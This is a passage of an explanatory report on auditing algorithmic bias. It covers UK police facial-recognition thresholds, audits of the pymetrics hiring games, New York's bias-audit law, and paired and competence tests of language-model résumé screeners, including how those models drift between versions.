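Changing only the mix of probes reduced Black women's share of the wrong top candidates from 37% to 9% and raised white men's from 4% to 29%. The share of searches that returned anyone fell from 34% to 13%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does.

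This is correct, but it does not justify the algorithm's uneven errors. When the probe images were in proportion to arrests, Black women made up 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the people wrongly suggested. White men made up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those wrongly suggested.

The finding also means that even an unbiased algorithm could produce unequal outcomes. If police submit more photographs of young Black men, the software will wrongly suggest more young Black men, since most false candidates resemble the person in the photograph in race, sex and age. As with the arrest records behind COMPAS, the mix of photographs partly reflects where police look for crime. Changing the threshold or the software cannot correct that, but forces could monitor it by recording the apparent group of each person they search for.

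### Human review as the safeguard

The police case for the lower threshold depends on human review. The Home Office argues that the algorithm makes no decisions, that a trained operator and an investigating officer examine every possible match, and that these safeguards were in place long before the test. After the laboratory's findings, police reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

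Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, was unconvinced. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he told Wilding and Boffey. He added that wrong matches waste police resources. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match, so the absence of reported arrests is only limited reassurance.

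The laboratory did not test human review, which was outside its remit. Review may not remove the bias, for two reasons. The software selects the most similar faces from millions, so reviewers have to reject the strangers who look most like the suspect. To cancel the algorithm's disparity, they must also be more accurate for some groups than for others.

If reviewers caught nine in ten wrong candidates in every group, the share of searches at a threshold of 0.80 that end with a reviewer accepting the wrong person would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. The risk for Black women would still be about 100 times that for white women. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be especially sceptical of matches for the groups on which the software does worst. Doctors in the US care-management programme did little to correct a biased score, though comparing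 two faces is a different task.

The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them sufficiently. Forces did not always record their searches, and some had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Unrecorded searches make the safeguard difficult to audit because nobody can later establish why a person became a suspect or whether a reviewer made a mistake.

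The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the brief change in 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same searches, but there is no sign in them that forces have returned to a strict threshold.

Police could test the reviewers much as the laboratory tested the software. They could mix photographs of recruited people into the ordinary workload, leave those people out of the database, and count how often operators accept a stranger as a match. With enough recruits, they could compare error rates between groups. This would show whether human review protects people in practice, which training records cannot show.

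The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem more than a year after police chiefs did, and only the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The statement called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. When the ICO later audited five forces, it found lower compliance for searches of recorded images than for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

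### The replacement algorithm

The police could not retrain Cognitec's software, so their remaining option was to replace it. The Home Office chose an algorithm from the company Idemia. Idemia supplied a program, which the laboratory ran itself to test the algorithm on the same photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, because the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981. Idemia's scale is not comparable with Cognitec's.

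A perfect score makes it hard to detect differences between groups. If the software would wrongly match 5% of Black women to someone in the database, a random sample of 60 Black women would still have about a 5% chance of producing no wrong matches. Comparing the new algorithm with the old one is more informative at a lower threshold, where the new one does make mistakes.

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
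|---|---|---|
| True match rate | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| False match rate, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

At similar overall rates, Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly, and the remaining differences at this threshold are not statistically significant. This comparison is better evidence of an improvement than the perfect score because it does not depend on finding the ideal threshold.

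The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias", but this is true only at some settings. When the threshold was loose enough to give a 5% false match rate overall, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people. When the threshold was strict enough to miss 5% of true matches, the software found a significantly smaller share of Black women (90.2%) than of Black men (95.3%).

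The safe range may also disappear when police use the system. In a search of 19 million photographs, some strangers will probably score above 3,051, and blurred footage will push some correct matches below 3,981. Police would then face the same choice between losing leads and accepting false matches, though probably with smaller differences between groups.

Police were still using Cognitec's algorithm in December 2025, and the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of its replacement in early 2026. It is unclear whether the switch has happened. The inspectors found that the software is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the old algorithm was in use for at least part of the period they examined.

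On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for organisations that use facial recognition, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require police to publish the threshold they use and justify it with evidence from real searches.

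## Hiring games: a passed audit and a later finding of adverse impact

The National Physical Laboratory could count the errors of face-search software because it knew who was in every photograph. Employers can't do the same for hiring software, because they never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Even so, two teams of outside researchers audited a hiring tool made by the start-up pymetrics, and their results seem to conflict. In 2020 one team checked how pymetrics built its models and passed the company. In 2026 the other team published an analysis of four years of recommendations and found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs it could test.

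In US usage, a hiring process has adverse impact if it selects one group much less often than another, which usually means an impact ratio below 0.8. Such a ratio can prompt an investigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

### How the games became a score

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics had adapted from psychological experiments. Nobody won or lost. The software used records of how people played to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks.

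To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked the client to have at least 50 employees who currently held that job play the games. It then trained the model to tell these employees apart from random profiles in its database. Applicants who played like the employees scored high. The standard settings marked applicants in the lower half of the scale as "not recommended", which applied to 41.8% of applications on average. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to reconsider the applicants marked this way.

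The company also tried to limit differences between groups. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), pymetrics designed the games so that scores would not correlate with protected characteristics. It then tested each trained model on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had reported their race and sex, with each demographic group equally represented. If the lowest group's pass rate was less than 0.8 of the highest group's, a data scientist looked for another combination of game measurements that met this threshold, and if there was none, pymetrics did not release a model.

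### Why the employee data cannot be made neutral

In effect, the training label was "plays like our good employees". The US research institute Brookings points out that employers shape such data twice, first by choosing whom to hire and then by deciding what counts as a good employee. If a bank has rarely hired Black analysts, its 50 best analysts may include one Black person or none.

Cleaning the data would not fix this. No performance data exist for people who were never hired, just as no repayment data exist for applicants a lender rejected, and the performance ratings are partly managers' opinions. A role with 60 employees is too small to provide thousands of examples. Some of the people in the random profiles might have done the job well, so their profiles are not examples of bad employees.

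Balancing the data can also create false confidence. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues equalised the groups' success rates in data about age discrimination in hiring. The resulting models looked unbiased on the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected label bias in the test data.

pymetrics therefore left the employee data alone and constrained the model. Such a constraint can bring groups' pass rates closer together, but it cannot establish that resembling the current staff is a good reason to interview somebody.

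### The cooperative audit of 2020

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), a team from Northeastern University reported on what it called a cooperative audit, in which outside auditors examine a company's system with its consent and help. The team asked five questions:

- Did the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?
- Did any model use race or sex as an input?
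- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupted employee data?
- Could pymetrics staff release an unfair model, by accident or on purpose?
- Could the way pymetrics prepared its data make the test misleading?

The auditors had far more access than most outsiders get. They spent a day with pymetrics staff, read internal manuals and examined the source code. They also received the working files for seven completed models. The company had picked five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had wanted extensive changes to the fairness test. Only the seventh came with the data used to train and test it, so the auditors did most of their work on that model.

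pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and paid in full before it saw the findings. The lead auditor agreed not to work for a competitor, and published the contract and budget on his website, Wilson's *Algorithm Audits*. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and could publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though they did not write or change the audit's methods or results. These terms protected the auditors from pressure over their fee, but the two sides still had to agree on what the audit would cover.

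The code calculated the ratios correctly, and no model used demographic data as an input. The auditors tried to produce a biased model by manipulating the employee data, but every path through the code led to the fairness test. The software did not prevent employees from uploading an untested model, so pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered these safeguards reasonable.

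The fifth question took more work because some groups skipped games more often than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. This could have distorted the test, since groups also played differently. When the auditors filled the gaps with other methods, the model still passed, except at some very demanding cut-offs.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state". The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the 0.8 rule or test combined groups such as Black women, partly because an employer that chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations do not set could face a legal dispute. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks of models already in use, or whether the games predict job performance.

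*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability. The audit is a good example of a company letting outsiders check a promise, though pymetrics chose what to promise.

### What 4.2 million applications showed

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the actual recommendations. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto its publication.

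The researchers first pooled all the applications, then tested each position separately. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions in the analysis of Black applicants.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
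| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% | 0.80% | 0.46% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

In the pooled data, every group comfortably passed the 0.8 rule, as pymetrics researchers had reported. But when analyzed separately, 82 of the 772 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions were popular and received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

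Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each position, another 11,513 of those applications would have gone forward. The average gap was about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points between Black and white applicants in the pooled data.

The 2020 audit had left out groups defined by both race and gender, and these groups did no better. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

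### Ruling out chance

A ratio below 0.8 can easily arise by luck when a job has few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position only if the difference was also statistically significant. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. The test statistic is:

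z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the tool treated the groups alike.

Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.5, so the position counts as having adverse impact. If a second employer's tool recommends 24 of 40 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the rates and the ratio are the same, but z is only 1.1. The second tool might be equally biased, but the employer has too few applicants to show it.

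With 772 positions to test, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 39 false alarms even if no position had a real disparity. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positive findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.042 and 0.30, the first three results count as positive findings. The fourth does not, because it is below the usual limit of 0.05 but above its own limit of 0.04.

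The correction reduces the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82, of which about four might be false alarms. The researchers note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much legally, since a regulator may investigate a single employer.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

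| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 800 | 560 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 200 | 50 (25%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 610 (61%) | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1.00 |

In the finance job, the tool recommends Black applicants half as often as white applicants. In the pooled figures, Black applicants appear to do slightly better, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people.

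Pooling can also hide a disparity when a tool favours different groups in different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary of the study, gives a similar example. This effect probably explains less of the pymetrics result, because very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

Even combining positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 16.7% of the positions tested had adverse impact on them.

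Discrimination should be judged position by position, since people apply for particular jobs and US guidelines assess each job separately. But positions with few applicants provide too little evidence. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants of known race for the researchers to test the results for Black applicants.

### Why both results can be right

The 2020 auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a reference group before release. Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes for the people who applied. A model can pass the pre-release test and still have an adverse impact on a job's applicants if they differ from the reference group. For example, a bank that recruits at a few universities will attract different people from those in a database of past players.

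Chance in the earlier test is unlikely to explain such large gaps. A reference group of 10,000, split equally among five racial categories, has about 2,000 people in each. If half of them pass, the margin of error on the impact ratio is only about 0.06. Differences between applicant pools are a more plausible explanation, especially since the 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so the same model could pass for one job and fail for another.

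Wilson and colleagues had recognised this risk. They could not check directly whether the reference group resembled future applicants, and they regarded pymetrics's later checks on real applicants as a reasonable safeguard. The company said it withdrew any model that failed those checks and trained a replacement. Either the checks missed many of these positions, or the records include applicants whom a model screened before pymetrics replaced it. An audit of the later checks could have shown which was the case, but the 2020 audit did not cover them.

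### The same people rejected repeatedly

The second finding of Bommasani and colleagues concerns individuals instead of groups. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three employers, and every employer rejects 40% of them. If the decisions are unrelated, all three employers will reject about 64 people. If the employers use the same model, all three will reject 400. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios would be identical in both cases, so no one could tell the cases apart by auditing a single employer.

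pymetrics data could reveal this pattern because applicants kept the same identifier across employers. The company also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect every application for most of a year. Different employers shared 42 of the models, in which case a second application led to exactly the same score.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or only about 21 people, received no recommendation. This outcome would have been very rare if the decisions had been independent.

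For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent some 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such applicants in the pymetrics data may come from employers relying on a single vendor.

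Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. Independent human recruiters would also repeatedly reject applicants poorly suited to many jobs. Without a separate measure of ability, the study cannot show how many repeated rejections were mistakes.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. In a simulation limited to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

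### What the records leave out

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not have applicants' names, so they could not estimate race as the tax researchers had done. They expect they undercounted the positions and people affected, and they probably did, because they could not test many positions. But if the people who reported their race differed from those who did not, the measured gaps could be too large or too small.

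The records end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics. They contain little information about what its successor does now, or about tools that read résumés, including those built on language models.

The most serious gap is in the evidence on validity, meaning whether high scorers do the job better. If the games predict performance well, an employer may have a defence for some of the disparity, but if not, the tool screened out applicants of every race for no good reason. pymetrics gave the 2020 auditors a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of validity either.

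The study also cannot show whether the tool was worse than the recruiters it replaced. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that such tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers had no figures on how the same employers selected people without the tool. An employer that dropped the tool would return, as Amsterdam did, to human decisions that may also be biased.

### What New York's bias audits calculate

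New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

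For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may not use the median as its cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

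The city allows auditors to combine data from all the employers that use a tool. This is practical because a new user has no data and a small employer has too little. But even an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a statistically significant audit, may rely on pooled results if it contributes its data.

A pooled audit of the pymetrics records would have looked reassuring. Among the study's four racial groups, split by sex, Asian women had the lowest selection rate (51.9%) and white men had the highest (58.3%), a ratio of 0.89. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact separately for each position.

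The required calculations use only the tool's output and the candidates' demographic data, so they don't test whether the tool predicts job performance. This makes the audit cheap and avoids the problem of biased performance records, but a tool that picked people at random would get excellent results. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, based on 12 applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would not require the employer to stop using the tool or to show that culture fit predicts anything, though other discrimination laws still apply.

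### Few published audits, and gaps in those

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies can use the same software and only one of them may have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

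Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help somebody bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer more. This may partly explain why nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024, posted by 31 organisations. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue. In this larger collection, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

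The researchers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit used. Several companies posted reports with identical figures, apparently from the same analysis. Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when real data are insufficient. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit did not test the tool.

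Missing demographic data weakened the results further. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the required calculations exclude those applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not give their race and all were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios, 70% could have been below 0.8. That figure relies on the extreme assumption that all the missing people belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, it fell to 28%.

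### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This is a poor way to find violations, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software screened them, let alone whether the law covered it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had received very few complaints, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies where the department had found one. The department had an arrangement to consult the city's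 technology office when deciding whether companies had complied, but it had not done so.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described stricter enforcement as a possibility if the department carried out these changes. Better enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but those audits could still pool data across jobs without assessing validity.

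Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools but does not require bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test for it in the job in dispute instead of relying on a vendor's average.

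## Language models that screen people and change after the audit

An employer that screens applications with a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google cannot build another model when one fails a fairness test, as pymetrics could. The employer rents the model. Its software sends the provider a résumé with written instructions, called the prompt, and receives text in reply. The provider trained the model on vast amounts of text, largely from the internet, and customers cannot inspect that text or correct it and retrain the model. There is also no label to replace, as there was in the care-management tool, because nobody trained a general-purpose model to predict who would do a particular job well.

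The customer does not control when the model changes either. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider withdraws the model or replaces it with a different one under the same name. An organisation can avoid both by running an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) on its own computers, but it still cannot repair the training data.

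### The paired test

An auditor without access to the model can still test how it behaves. In a paired test, the auditor makes two copies of an application that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name, submits both, and compares the decisions. Researchers have long tested human employers this way. With a language model, the auditor should submit each copy many times, because identical requests can produce different answers.

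Suppose an auditor submits four résumés 20 times under a name common in group A and 20 times under a name common in group B.

| Résumé | Recommended as A | Recommended as B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| 2 | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 points |
| 3 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −5 points |
| 4 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 25 points |

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two recommendation rates for résumé i, and n is the number of résumés, then:

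- estimated effect = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)
- standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √n

Here the effect is 10 percentage points in favour of group A. The differences have a standard deviation of 14.7 points, so the standard error is 7.4. With only four résumés, the margin of error is about 23 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 100 résumés and the same spread, the margin would be about 3 points. Auditors would learn little about other résumés by running the same four more times, as with extra photographs of the same people in the face-search test.

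The auditor also needs many names, or the test may measure a reaction to one name. The copies must otherwise be identical. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés in male and female versions to five models, including the old GPT-3.5. On average, the models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic". The researchers then varied names and wording separately on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

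An average can also hide large effects on individuals. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on résumés for 14 jobs in India. Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no statistically significant difference overall. Yet one model scored a software developer's résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Other differences went in the opposite direction.

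Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each decision separately. The auditor scores a person twice, once as recorded and once with the group cues set to those of the advantaged group, and flags the case if the decision changes. On US census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest caught 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. Barach did not test language models, which would need several runs of each version to separate the effect of the cue from random variation.

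### What identical applications leave out

A paired test measures the effect of the cue the auditor changed. It cannot detect a disparity that arises because real applicants from different groups have different histories.

Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants with unbroken careers and 20% of those with a career gap, whatever their sex. A paired test finds no bias, because both copies of each résumé have the same career history. But if 40% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have a gap, the model will recommend 44% of the women and 56% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.79. Differences in schooling can have the same effect. *PopResume* (2026) criticises cue-swapping tests because they do not separate the routes by which a disparity arises and because they break the natural links between group and qualifications. An employer therefore also needs the selection rates of its real applicants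 for each job.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models favoured résumés written by the same model. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. Simple interventions cut this bias by more than half in many cases. A test that changed only the name on a résumé would have missed this bias, because both copies would have had the same author.

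### Testing competence first

A paired test also cannot show whether the model judges applications well. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested this on the free versions of eight chat services in mid-2025. The first experiment used three invented résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources (HR) and fraud prevention, under 18 names and with the name removed. Grok 3 appeared neutral on the finance and HR résumés, giving every racial and gender group the same average score as the nameless versions.

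The second experiment also tested each résumé against the wrong jobs. For the HR job, Grok 3 scored the HR résumé 92, the fraud résumé 92 and the finance résumé 89. GPT-4o gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24. Grok 3 was also easy to fool with vocabulary. It scored a service worker with no finance experience 15 for a finance director's job, but 92 when the résumé included nonsensical uses of finance terms, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital.

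Providers have since released newer models, so these scores illustrate a kind of failure but are weak evidence about current products. Any model could still fail this way, because a screener that gives nearly everyone the same score will pass almost any comparison between groups.

An employer can test competence without hiring records. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, start from a job description and write a résumé that meets exactly the stated requirements. They remove some required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or add some preferred ones to create a stronger candidate. Because one résumé in each pair has everything the other has and more, the right answer is known. The measure is simple:

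competence score = pairs in which the model picks the better candidate / all pairs

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, averaged 96%, compared with 50% for guessing, though many of the models tested scored below 95%. The researchers then gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates with different demographic cues. A sound screener should call each pair a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each group about half the time.

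Passing this test is a minimum requirement. Real applicants rarely have all of a rival's qualifications plus one more, and the test does not show how a model weighs five years' experience against a better degree.

The form of the answer also matters. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5. But when it had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time. A paired test of those yes-or-no answers might well have found no difference between names, because even badly weakened résumés passed. The order of the résumés mattered too, and when comparing two résumés, two of the four models picked the stronger one less than half the time if it came first.

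An audit should begin by submitting identical applications repeatedly to see how much the scores vary. It should then test the model on pairs of candidates where one is known to be better, presenting each pair in both orders, and on résumés meant for other jobs. If the model fails these tests, the employer has enough reason not to use it, even if its results are equal across groups. The next step is to compare applications that differ only in a name or other cue to group membership, using the same prompt and answer format that the employer will use.

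### One audit, repeated over 13 months

A model that passes these tests may later change. Facchini ran the same paired test three times, in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. Each model acted as an investor, read a short start-up pitch, and decided whether to invest and how much.

Only the founder varied, across two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, and an elite and a less prestigious university in each of three countries. That made 216 founders, and each model judged each of them 25 times per pitch. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua. The study is about how long a measurement of the preference for their graduates stays true, so Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair.

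Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Both rounds used the same dated version name and identical prompts. The table gives the differences in investment, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| GPT-4.1's preference | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
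| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966. The advantage of a French name disappeared, and the penalties for studying in China or Britain shrank. Most of these changes were much larger than those between September and October 2026, which suggests that they were more than ordinary variation, but the small change for women was not much larger.

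The evidence of change is strong for the nine effects Facchini measured taken together, but weak for any single effect. Together, they differed between the two years (p = 0.005). The fall in the elite advantage was significant when Facchini treated each call as a separate observation (p = 0.029), but far from significant when the unit of analysis was the 36 founder names (p = 0.585). The second test better indicates how the model would treat founders with other names. The cause is unknown because the 2025 responses do not show which model produced them. OpenAI may have changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or substituted another model.

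Facchini then compared each 2025 model with its provider's newer one.

| Provider | Older model | Elite advantage | Newer model | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

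Every model favoured elite graduates, but the change in the size of that advantage was significant only for DeepSeek after correction for all the comparisons. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders and its newer one 33 points more often, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement. The older and newer models, except OpenAI's, were tested a year apart, so some of the difference could have other causes.

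### When to repeat an audit

New York lets an employer rely on a bias audit for up to a year. None of the providers whose documents Facchini examined promises a year's notice before withdrawing a model. Their stated notice periods for established models range from none to six months, and no contract guarantees a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral both state six months as their normal period, but each gave three months' notice for a model in the study. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced the change in a changelog. From that day, an audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash no longer described the model that users received when they requested it by name.

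Facchini advises customers to request a fixed version where the provider offers one and to record which model answered each request. Customers should run a new audit after a withdrawal notice, a redirected model name or a change in the recorded version. They should also save the exact prompt and scoring rules so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Each audit should cover both who is selected and what they receive, because DeepSeek's bias moved from one to the other.

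Cut-offs also need rechecking when the model changes, as they did when the fracture detector moved to another hospital. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across four models.

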